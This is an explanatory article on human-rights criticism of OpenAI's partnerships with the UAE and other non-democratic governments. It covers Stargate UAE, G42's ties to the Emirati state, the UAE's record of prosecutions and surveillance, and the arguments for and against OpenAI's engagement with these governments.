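# Human-rights criticism of OpenAI's partnerships with the UAE and other non-democratic governments

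## What OpenAI promised and what it agreed with non-democratic governments

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments. It offered to help countries build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and bring AI into public services, and said that this would spread "democratic AI". Two weeks later it announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Journalists and policy commentators have argued that the partnership contradicts the slogan. Human rights groups have raised related objections, though more often about Gulf technology deals in general than about OpenAI. OpenAI says that working with such governments does more for openness than refusing to.

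Much of this argument depends on what OpenAI actually undertook to do, and some press accounts appear to have got that wrong.

### Democratic AI and the offer to governments

OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect and incorporate "long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: users' freedom to decide for themselves how they use and steer AI, "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", and open markets with free competition between companies. The second is the hardest for a company to meet, because it depends largely on what the government does after signing the deal, whereas a company can offer users choices through its own products.

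OpenAI also wrote that respect for democratic processes and human rights is critical to AI safety, but it did not require partner countries to be democracies. It made the offer to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". Under that wording, an absolute monarchy can qualify by choosing to build on those rails. OpenAI contrasted them with authoritarian AI that serves to consolidate power.

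Partners could get help with data centres on their own soil, a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, security controls for the models, and a national start-up fund with money from both sides. In return, they would invest in Stargate, the data centre project OpenAI had announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. OpenAI described this as investing in "continued US-led AI leadership". It aimed for ten projects in a first phase. Not every partner needs a data centre. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said on a panel covered by Fortune (2025) that the company would fit its work to each country, including those that could not afford to build on the UAE's scale.

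All of this was to happen in coordination with the US government. In a later paper on the programme's security, OpenAI said its guiding principles included building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. In Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, similarly said he hoped to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails". OpenAI therefore uses "democratic" both to refer to principles such as limits on government power and to distinguish American technology from Chinese. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs American models on American chips is plainly democratic in the second sense, but this leaves open whether it is consistent with limits on government power.

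### Stargate UAE

The UAE and US governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt "AI campus" in Abu Dhabi in mid-May 2025, during President Trump's visit, with a 1-gigawatt first phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On 22 May, the companies involved named the first phase Stargate UAE in a joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply the chips and Cisco the networking and security. SoftBank was also a partner. The companies expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. They did not specify who decides which customers may use the machines, or for what.

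Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the release that the platform would let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models, so government use was part of the plan from the start.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments" in the Abu Dhabi cluster and, with Emirati money, in Stargate sites in the United States. Axios reported that for every dollar the UAE puts into the Abu Dhabi project, one dollar would go into American AI infrastructure. A single unnamed source told Axios that the total could reach $20 billion, with $8 to $10 billion for each side. That estimate now looks low for the Gulf side, since Reuters put the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster alone at $30 billion in September 2026. The US government also had to approve the deal because it controls exports of advanced chips.

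OpenAI was vaguer about ChatGPT, and reporters seem to have read too much into what it said. OpenAI wrote that the UAE would become the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people across the country access to its technology. Axios reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, then a $20-a-month subscription, for its entire population. The Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times (2025) found that the many reports of free subscriptions cited no direct source, and suggested that they were based on OpenAI's "nationwide" sentence. People in the UAE could already use both the free and paid versions.

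Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) then reported OpenAI's denial that the agreement included free individual subscriptions. The article seems to be wrong about which model the free version used, so it would be weak evidence by itself. Better evidence came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced "a world's first partnership" to offer ChatGPT Plus to all citizens of a country. That country was Malta, where people get a free year once they complete a course. OpenAI would hardly have called this a first if every UAE resident already had the same thing. It is safe to read the UAE agreement as promising access but not free Plus. OpenAI did not explain what "enabling" ChatGPT would add in a country where it was already available.

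### Who controls G42

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. At the time of the launch, he also chaired Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. Reuters describes G42 as a firm he controls.

Outside investors do hold shares in G42. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's official press service, calls Microsoft a minority shareholder, and Microsoft's Brad Smith sits on the board. So does Egon Durban of the American investment firm Silver Lake, who joined when his firm invested. But the board also includes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, whom Silver Lake identified when it invested as chairman of the emirate's finance department. Western shareholders may have some influence over how G42 behaves, but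 they do not make it independent of the state, and the man who heads it is also responsible for national security. These state ties matter more to a dispute about governments amassing control than the exact distribution of shares.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties in every country each year, gives the UAE 18 out of 100 in *United Arab Emirates* (2026). This puts the country in the lowest category, "Not Free". Freedom House notes that the UAE holds limited elections for an advisory body, but all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven rulers.

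### Construction, and a war

G42 began building Stargate UAE in 2025. In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

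*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Four of its six anonymous sources said that the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground construction. The first phase, the part that concerns OpenAI, was to continue at its site with added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review, which did not rule out a redesign. OpenAI spoke of "good progress".

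Two of the Reuters sources said that officials might put the facilities with the most sensitive data, "such as that used by the military", inside mountains. This bears on rights as well as on safety from missiles, because it means the wider project may well host military data. The Reuters account does not connect that data with OpenAI's models or with the cluster that OpenAI is to operate.

State-backed companies kept building during the war after taking steps to protect workers at its height, according to people familiar with the work cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in a Saudi business daily. It is less clear whether the first 200 megawatts will be running on time. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as "expected" during the year, and no announcement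 that they are running appears to have followed.

### The November 2026 agreements

OpenAI has been working with the Emirati state without waiting for Stargate UAE. On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News carried the official text from the state news agency, WAM, in *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

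The Machine-Readable Government initiative is the agreement closest to the ordinary business of government. Abu Dhabi translates a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can process. An AI system then helps officials with routine checks, such as whether a permit application complies with the rules, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. Officials keep oversight and remain accountable for the final decision. The emirate's agriculture and food safety authority is already using a pilot for food imports.

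This is about as harmless as any state use of AI, and traceable reasons could make officials less arbitrary. But Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government, and the same method would work outside food, for permits that matter much more to a person's freedom. The assurance about final decisions also rests on the government's word, since *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed it from the official statement.

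The other three agreements all involve Inception42, a subsidiary of G42:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026), this is a multiyear deal built on OpenAI Frontier, a platform that coordinates AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence).
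- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risk.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will work together for five years to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education in the UAE.

The five-year agreement probably has the widest reach. OpenAI supplies models and engineers, Inception42 supplies applied AI and consultancy, and the two deliver systems to large Emirati organisations. OpenAI provides the consumer version of ChatGPT directly to users, but under this agreement a company from Sheikh Tahnoon's group is an intermediary between OpenAI and at least some of the institutions that will use its models.

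For the government pilot and for ADNOC, the models run on computers inside the UAE, and so under Emirati jurisdiction. The official text does not specify whether those computers belong to Stargate UAE, gives no prices, and lists no uses that the contracts forbid. Al-Monitor noted that the signing came while OpenAI was seeking money from Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round.

### Kazakhstan, Jordan and the classroom programme

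OpenAI's other dealings with non-democratic governments are mostly about education. In January 2026, OpenAI launched Education for Countries as part of OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2026). It offers ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for schools and universities, along with teacher training and joint research on how AI affects learning. The first group to join included three countries that Freedom House does not class as Free (the UAE, Kazakhstan and Jordan), as well as Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the conference of Italian university rectors.

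A classroom licence differs from a data centre or a government system. It gives a teacher an account that OpenAI can end. It doesn't leave a computing cluster in the country or involve a model in officials' decisions on people's applications. It still raises questions about rights, such as who can read what teachers type and what the chatbot will tell them about their own government. The second question becomes more serious if OpenAI adapts the product to the country, because OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) includes respect for local laws among the aims of localization. But critics who treat the licences for Kazakhstan's teachers and the gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as the same offence weaken their own argument by overlooking these differences.

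Kazakhstan's agreement grew out of a memorandum signed in November 2025 during President Tokayev's visit to the United States. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative* (2026) gives the terms reported by the ministry of science and higher education. The parties to the main agreement are OpenAI, the company Freedom Holding and a regional partner, Bilim Group. Educational institutions receive 165,000 free ChatGPT Edu licences. Nearly all are for staff rather than pupils, with 100,000 going to educators in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 to administrators and university teachers, and 2,200 to participants in Astana Hub, a technology centre.

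OpenAI (2026) reported that by May 2026 more than 84,000 Kazakh educators had completed training, and that 44,000 active users had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. The average of about 34 prompts each suggests real but moderate use. Freedom House's *Kazakhstan* (2026) scores the country 23 out of 100 and rates it Not Free. On the question closest to this programme, which covers academic freedom and political indoctrination in education, Kazakhstan gets two points out of four and the UAE gets one.

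Jordan is the milder case. Freedom House's *Jordan* (2026) rates it Partly Free, with a score of 34 out of 100. Voters elect the lower house of parliament, but the king dominates politics and the chamber has little power in practice. Jordan had left the Not Free category only a year earlier, when its score rose by one point. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) credited a new electoral system with making elections more competitive. Jordan's main project is Siraj, an AI assistant for education that belongs to a wider national initiative under the National Council for Future Technology. OpenAI says over a million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" with it. The figure is much larger than Kazakhstan's, but OpenAI does not specify how often they use the assistant or how much of it OpenAI supplies.

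## The case that partnering with the UAE contradicts "democratic AI"

Critics have focused on the UAE and paid little attention to the classrooms in Kazakhstan and Jordan. They make three complaints: that OpenAI misdescribes the UAE partnership, that the partnership gives an unelected government more power over people, and that it will make other countries reluctant to criticise that government. Writers often combine these complaints, but each depends on different facts. For example, someone could think the "democratic AI" slogan is dishonest without believing that the data centre will hurt anyone.

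### A false label

In a 2025 Financial Times column, *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, attacked the "democratic AI" slogan. She contrasted OpenAI's promise to prevent governments from using AI to "amass control" with the record of its first partner, the UAE. Freedom House scored the country at 18 out of 100, and the US State Department itself had documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there. Schaake found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could build "democratic rails" in a country hostile to free expression.

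The State Department's findings are awkward for OpenAI because the company runs the programme in coordination with the US government. The department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and repression of people living abroad. It adds that the Emirati government took no credible steps to identify and punish the officials responsible. Its summary does not mention political prisoners.

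Schaake's argument holds only if the UAE is about as repressive as these bodies think and "democratic" means more than "American". OpenAI's own definition settles the second point in her favour. A narrower defence is that a company can sell a democratic product to an undemocratic customer, just as a foreign newspaper doesn't become state propaganda when someone buys it in Dubai. This defence works fairly well for ChatGPT on a private phone, but much less well for systems that OpenAI builds with the state.

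Most of the column is instead about American power over the partner countries. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, US law enforcement can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Schaake also cites reports that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. She expects governments that join the programme to find that Washington can switch off their AI. If so, Washington would have a way to restrain the Emirati state. But Schaake expects it to use that power for American commercial and strategic ends, which would do little to help Emirati dissidents.

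### Rights belong to people, not governments

Kat Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, distinguishes between a country's government and its people. OpenAI offers countries their own AI, but governments sign the agreements. In The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, Duffy said that "human rights accrue to humans". In her view, a company that supplies AI to a government that doesn't protect its citizens' free expression is helping that government consolidate control over civil and political rights rather than democratizing anything. She called it "naive and dangerous" to confuse providing services to a government with providing them to individuals.

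Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more cautious in the same article. She thought that AI attuned to ordinary people's needs, in their own languages, could have real value, but that partnering with states raises serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands. SMEX, a digital rights group that works on the Arab world, agrees about the value because Western platforms often misread Arabic dialects and take down legitimate speech as a result. Bogen's question is what OpenAI will do when the UAE government asks it to suppress an answer or hand over a conversation.

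Another American company has already faced such a demand. In March 2026 the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on regional conflicts and security, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). Meta found that the content broke none of its own rules but restricted access anyway. OpenAI might not do the same, but it may be more exposed than Meta was, since it runs its models on computers inside the UAE for some customers. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* quotes an unnamed political adviser who expected that any existing restriction on speech "would also apply to OpenAI". An anonymous remark on a summary site is poor evidence, though an exception for OpenAI in Emirati law would be surprising.

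The Preamble draws on Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, to explain why AI might be worse than the tools the state already has. He argues that repression has always needed many people, and some of them refuse to cooperate. Soldiers decline to fire, police officers leak, and officials stall. Automation removes the people who could refuse. The article also cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that found less unrest in cities after they adopted AI surveillance. The finding helps explain why an autocrat would want AI, but it concerns surveillance systems rather than general-purpose language models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models would help suppress unrest.

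The least certain step in Duffy's argument is that the partnership would give the state something it lacks. The UAE had cameras and spyware long before its deal with OpenAI. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, whose view MEA Tech Watch summarised, expects the Chinese AI already in Emirati surveillance systems to stay there for years. Cameras and spyware collect far more than officials can get through, and a language model might help by summarising messages, sorting them and flagging the ones that matter. So far, the only government use that Abu Dhabi has described in any detail is the pilot for food imports, and nobody has publicly shown that an Emirati agency has used OpenAI's models against a critic. The argument is therefore a prediction based on what this government does with other technology.

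### Dependence and silence

Alainna Liloia, a researcher on the Arab Gulf, is more concerned with what other governments will tolerate from the UAE than with what the country does with AI. In *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI* (2025), she argues that the more enmeshed the UAE becomes in the world's AI industry, the harder or less attractive it becomes for allies to challenge it. The UAE makes itself useful to Washington's AI plans by offering land, money and infrastructure for data centres. Leaders who need its help may hold back pressure they would otherwise apply.

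Her example is Sudan, where she says the UAE has supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army. The UAE denies arming the group, but there is substantial evidence that it has. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates*, describes a growing body of evidence: Human Rights Watch and France 24 found the group using munitions that the Emirati military had previously acquired, and Reuters and The New York Times reported that the UAE had funnelled weapons through an airbase in eastern Chad. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* adds that Chinese guided bombs and howitzers used in Sudan almost certainly came through the UAE. Sudan accused the UAE before the International Court of Justice of violating the Genocide Convention. In May 2025 the court dismissed the case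 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

Even if the UAE has armed the group, Liloia's argument still depends on AI being a reason for other governments' restraint, and they already had plenty of others. The UAE is a "major defense partner" of the United States and hosts American troops, and the United States implemented more than $33.5 billion in arms sales to it between 1950 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). Langlois, in *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, notes that President Biden restricted arms sales to Gulf states, partly over human rights, and later reversed himself. Human Rights Watch makes a similar complaint about Britain, whose planned trade agreement with the Gulf states contains no explicit human rights commitments. Oil, bases and arms explain most of the restraint, and AI's contribution would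 be hard to measure.

One fact Liloia cites also counts against the idea that the UAE has become immune to pressure. When she wrote in August 2025, a preliminary deal to send it Nvidia chips was reportedly on hold because American officials feared China would get access to them. Washington could still hold back something the UAE badly wanted. But its reported concern was China, and nobody reported that political prisoners were a factor.

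The argument may fit OpenAI better than it fits governments. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 to $30 billion. A company that needs that much money has an obvious reason not to embarrass potential investors. There is no evidence that the money has changed what OpenAI says or does about rights in the UAE, but it could do so without any investor asking for a change.

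### Political rights and the mass trials

All three arguments assume that the Emirati state represses its critics. On this the evidence is overwhelming.

Freedom House gives the UAE 18 points out of 100, with 5 out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties. The country scores zero for free elections to its top office, independent media and an independent judiciary, and two out of four for both religious practice and safeguards against corruption. Reporters Without Borders ranks it 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up six places from the year before but still in the worst category, according to State Media Monitor.

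The best-known prosecutions go back to a 2011 petition in which reformers called for political change. A number of Emiratis had formed an independent advocacy group the year before. In the 2013 trial known as UAE94, a court jailed dozens of activists for founding an organisation that allegedly aimed to overthrow the government, which they denied. In 2023 the authorities put at least 84 people on trial under the counterterrorism law. Human Rights Watch points out that most had already been convicted in 2013 on similar or identical grounds. An appeal court upheld 53 of the convictions in March 2025. In June the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of another 24 cases and imposed life sentences, bringing the number of defendants serving life to 67, by Amnesty International's count.

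The government treats these as terrorism cases rather than speech cases, but Amnesty says the acts behind the convictions were forming the group and signing the petition. The government can also designate people as terrorists without trial. In January 2025 it designated 11 dissidents and their relatives, along with eight British companies linked to them, over alleged ties to the Muslim Brotherhood. According to Human Rights Watch, only two of the 11 had previously been accused or convicted of terrorism, and anyone in the UAE who communicates with the people on the list risks life in prison.

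Ahmed Mansoor, a poet and blogger who documented abuses, was among the defendants in the second trial. Police arrested him in March 2017, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018, and the mass trial added 15 years. In *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*, PEN International named him one of its cases for the Day of the Imprisoned Writer in November 2026. PEN cites reports that the prison has kept him in an isolation ward, in a cell with no bed or drinking water. Because outsiders can't easily check these reports, PEN also asks the UAE to let United Nations experts visit him.

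### Arrests over online posts in 2026

The most important law for internet users is the 2021 cybercrime law, which prohibits sharing information that the authorities consider "misleading" or harmful to the state's reputation. Freedom House gave the UAE 28 out of 100 in its 2025 internet freedom ratings, with zero points on both state surveillance and penalties for online activity. It cut the penalties score from two to zero after the sentences against Mansoor and four others.

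Prosecutors used the law heavily after Iran began firing on the Gulf. According to Amnesty International, Emirati authorities announced the arrest or detention of at least 375 people between 3 March and 8 April 2026 for acts such as publishing and circulating videos of the attacks. Abu Dhabi police announced 109 in a single day. The Irish Times reported in *British tourist among 20 charged in Dubai over videos* (2026) that a 60-year-old British man, apparently a tourist, was one of 20 people facing charges in Dubai.

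The government had a real security concern, because missiles were landing and footage of air defences can help an enemy. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that some of the accused had circulated AI-generated clips of fictitious strikes on landmarks. Amnesty accepts that states may restrict some speech in wartime if the limits are clear, necessary and proportionate, but these limits were not. The attorney general, Hamad Al Shamsi, said that publishing such clips, "whether real or fabricated", could affect public security and supply hostile media with material, according to SOFX's *UAE and Gulf states arrest dozens over social media posts*. By that reasoning, people can be punished even if the video they share is real. The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of about $27,200, and foreigners also face deportation.

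The authorities also acted on private messages. *In the UAE, a Private Message Can Cost You Everything* (2026), by ADHRB, a rights group that works on the Gulf, describes a British flight attendant who sent a photograph of a drone to a private WhatsApp chat and asked whether it was safe to walk through the airport. He faced up to two years in prison. Of all the wartime cases, this one is closest to how people use a chatbot, because he could as easily have sent the photograph and question to ChatGPT.

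The UAE detained Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian poet, in a case that war does not explain. He had posted a video from Syria that criticised the governments of Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Lebanon handed him to the UAE in January 2025, and he disappeared into custody. United Nations experts publicly asked where he was. On 27 August 2026 the cybercrime circuit of an Abu Dhabi court sentenced him to ten years for his online statements. The president pardoned him about a week later, Stockwood (2026) reported for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon*. In 2024 the president had similarly pardoned 57 Bangladeshis jailed by a court after protests.

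The pardons did real good, but they also mean that a person's freedom after a prosecution for speech can depend on one man's decision. Not everyone is pardoned. Human Rights Watch's *A Year On, Critic Remains in Detention* (2026) reports that a South Sudanese political commentator was still being held without charge in an Emirati prison in September 2026, a year after his arrest.

### Spyware, cameras and G42

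Mansoor was also an early target of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that lets an operator read the contents of a phone. SMEX lists him among the activists, journalists and lawyers whom Gulf governments targeted with it. SMEX also mentions an allegation that a senior Emirati royal used Pegasus against his former wife and her lawyers during a custody case in Britain. In 2021 the English High Court found that agents of the royal, Dubai's ruler, had probably done so. He denied it, and the UAE has rejected reports that it spies on journalists.

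Dubai's police advertise their surveillance camera programme, Oyoon. It began in 2018, had 300,000 cameras by 2023 according to SMEX, and combines facial recognition with number-plate reading and behaviour analysis. The police say it is for public safety, and much of its daily use may be ordinary policing. The objection is that if the police also used it to follow a dissident, no independent court or press could reveal it. SMEX does not connect OpenAI with Oyoon.

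The evidence about G42 itself is more mixed, though critics often present allegations against it as settled. Its ties to the state are not in doubt. *Beyond Techwashing*, Al Khatib's essay for the AI Now Institute, describes G42 as an arm of the state and says one of its companies has also worked with the interior ministry on a civil defence system.

ToTok was a free messaging app that became popular in the UAE, where many rival calling services did not work. In 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that Emirati intelligence used it to track users' conversations and movements. One of its creators defended the app. Al Khatib, whose essay misprints the name as "TikTok", treats the spying as fact and criticises G42 for its ties to the app. The Associated Press headline she cites calls it a "suspected" spying app, which is safer wording because the officials were anonymous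 and no court has tested the claim. If the report was right, a company in Sheikh Tahnoon's group had links to a messaging app that Emirati intelligence secretly used for surveillance, an especially troubling precedent for OpenAI's choice of partner.

The allegations about China are even weaker evidence on human rights. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of a US congressional committee on China, wrote that his committee had found links between G42 and a network of Emirati and Chinese entities involved in rights abuses. He did not disclose the documents behind this claim. G42 strongly denied the accusations and said it had aligned itself commercially with American partners since 2022.

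### Who has criticised OpenAI by name

The rights groups that documented most of this record have said little about OpenAI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty don't mention the company in their UAE chapters. They, or groups such as Access Now and FairSquare, may have criticised the partnership elsewhere, but no such statement has become part of the public debate.

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) is the statement easiest to misread. It appeared two months after President Trump's Gulf tour and objects to the deals that companies made there without human rights commitments. It discusses the Saudi AI company Humain and Elon Musk's xAI, and mentions OpenAI only as the maker of ChatGPT, to explain what sort of model Humain is building. The centre wants companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm their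 business may do to people's rights, preventing it and reporting on it. That demand applies equally to Stargate UAE, though the centre did not direct it there. SMEX names OpenAI once, as a member of the American Stargate project, in which an Abu Dhabi fund invests.

Bogen, of the digital rights organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, comes closest to an exception, and she was commenting on OpenAI's own programme. But in her published remark she raises a question about governments in general, and does not name the UAE or condemn the deal.

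Campaigners are willing to bring human rights complaints against OpenAI. *OpenAI Faces UN Human Rights Complaint Over AI Data Centre Emissions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that two groups, ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, filed one with United Nations experts on 2 December 2026 over the company's carbon emissions.

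## OpenAI's case for engagement, compared with other companies' Gulf deals

OpenAI tells its critics that staying away would do less good. Jason Kwon told WIRED in October 2025 that engaging with governments such as the UAE's is a "bet", and that such bets have sometimes worked and sometimes not. He was more candid than OpenAI's launch documents, which mention no risk that the programme might strengthen an autocracy. Whether the bet is reasonable, even though it might fail, depends on what OpenAI's presence changes and whether the company would notice if it were failing.

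### The argument for going in

The UAE has money, electricity and its own AI company, so it would have used language models with or without OpenAI. The engagement argument is therefore strongest when it concerns which models the country uses and who runs them. Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish models that anyone can download. A government that downloads one can remove its safeguards and use it for any purpose, without dealing with the developer again. If it rents a model from OpenAI instead, it depends on a company that sets rules for the model's use, can look for abuse, could end the service and has to answer to American courts and journalists. Abu Dhabi's officials use OpenAI's models through what Stanciuc calls its "local inference service", which suggests that the company still runs the models for them, although the computers are in the UAE.

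If OpenAI had refused to work with the UAE, another American company would probably have taken its place. This weakens the usual, cruder form of the argument, which is that China will fill the gap if American companies refuse. Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, more than a year before OpenAI's deal. The UAE can also use American and Chinese AI together. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) reported that G42's chief technology officer, on a panel with Kwon, suggested using open-source models in government services where other options cost too much.

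OpenAI's presence doesn't keep Chinese models out. It may win market share for American models, which matters to Washington, but the human-rights argument for engagement holds only if OpenAI's models take over sensitive work that a less restricted system would otherwise have done. Nobody has shown that this is happening.

OpenAI also points to the American government's involvement. It says it developed Stargate UAE "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and describes the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Chip export controls do give Washington leverage, but Schaake's column suggests doubt about what it would use that leverage for. On the Gulf tour that produced the Abu Dhabi campus, President Trump told an audience in Riyadh that the region's success had not come from Westerners lecturing it on how to live. Schwartz reported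 that when critics raised national security, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States".

The benefit to residents deserves more attention than critics give it. Most people in the UAE are foreigners, many of them low-paid workers. A Nepali builder can ask ChatGPT in Nepali whether his employer may keep his passport, in a country with no independent press to explain his rights. He could already do that before May 2025, so the partnership deserves credit only for what it adds, such as better Arabic or wider use in schools. Critics who oppose the data centre are not asking OpenAI to end his access to ChatGPT.

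The Emirati side makes a different case. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial published the day after the November signings, presents Abu Dhabi as proof that advanced technology and "reliable government" can reinforce one another. The newspaper belongs to a media group controlled by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and another of the president's brothers, so this is close to an official view. There is some truth in the argument, since many people would like their permits processed quickly and by consistent rules. But a reliable government isn't necessarily an accountable one, and a state can issue permits efficiently while jailing people for their videos.

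The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the relationship as one of trust between states, calling it a "gold standard" for technology partnerships and citing a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework for Emirati investment in the American economy. Altman's statement at the November signings was closer to the Emirati case than to Kwon's. According to Stanciuc, he praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE for "setting a bold, global standard" in bringing AI into the public and private sectors. His statement does not suggest that OpenAI regards the partnership as a gamble.

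### The comparison with China

WIRED compared Kwon's bet with American hopes for China in 2000. That year President Clinton urged Congress to normalise trade with China before it joined the World Trade Organization. He argued that trade and the internet would weaken the Communist Party's hold, and joked that controlling the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China became far richer, and the party learned to control the internet.

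The companies that went into China are a closer parallel to OpenAI than the trade policy is. Google opened a censored search engine there in 2006, arguing that some information was better than none. It gave up in 2010, after hackers had targeted the email accounts of human rights activists. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them convict Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed details of a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. Yahoo had a business in China and said that it had to obey local law. OpenAI could face a similar demand for user information in Abu Dhabi.

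The comparison with Clinton's case for engaging China is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. The UAE is a small country that relies on American chips and hosts American troops, which gives Washington leverage it never had over China. But the comparison is also too generous to OpenAI, because Clinton explained how engagement was supposed to work. He argued that private business and internet access would create demands that the Communist Party could not contain. The UAE has been rich, open to trade and online for decades without its politics loosening, and OpenAI has not explained why a data centre would change that.

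The UAE's neighbour Qatar offers a better precedent. Before the 2022 World Cup, Qatar faced years of critical reports on its treatment of migrant workers, and a complaint from trade union delegates at the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. It let the agency open an office in Doha, and in 2020 it dropped the rule that workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Enforcement has been patchy, and Qatar did not become a democracy. But outsiders secured a real change while continuing to deal with the government, having stated what they wanted and with an independent body there to check on progress.

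### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI has made no comparable demand of the UAE in public. It has not asked for the release of Ahmed Mansoor or anyone else, and it has not named a law or an arrest that would make it suspend work. Its red-line principles restrict how people may use its models, which is different from asking a government to change. At the panel Schwartz covered, Kwon said, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." That is hard to reconcile with the engagement argument, which depends on OpenAI having some influence over what its government partners do.

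OpenAI could put some pressure on Abu Dhabi, because Abu Dhabi wants to be known for running its government on the best models. Al-Monitor noted that the November deals boosted the UAE's AI ambitions when the Iran war was putting them under pressure. Losing OpenAI would be embarrassing, but it would not leave Abu Dhabi without AI, because Microsoft is already there and other suppliers would be glad to replace OpenAI. OpenAI also wants more from the UAE than it has received so far. In October 2026 it was negotiating a commercial deal for additional Emirati computing power, according to a CNBC report that cited one person and was relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). OpenAI may also be developing the dependence that Liloia sees in other governments.

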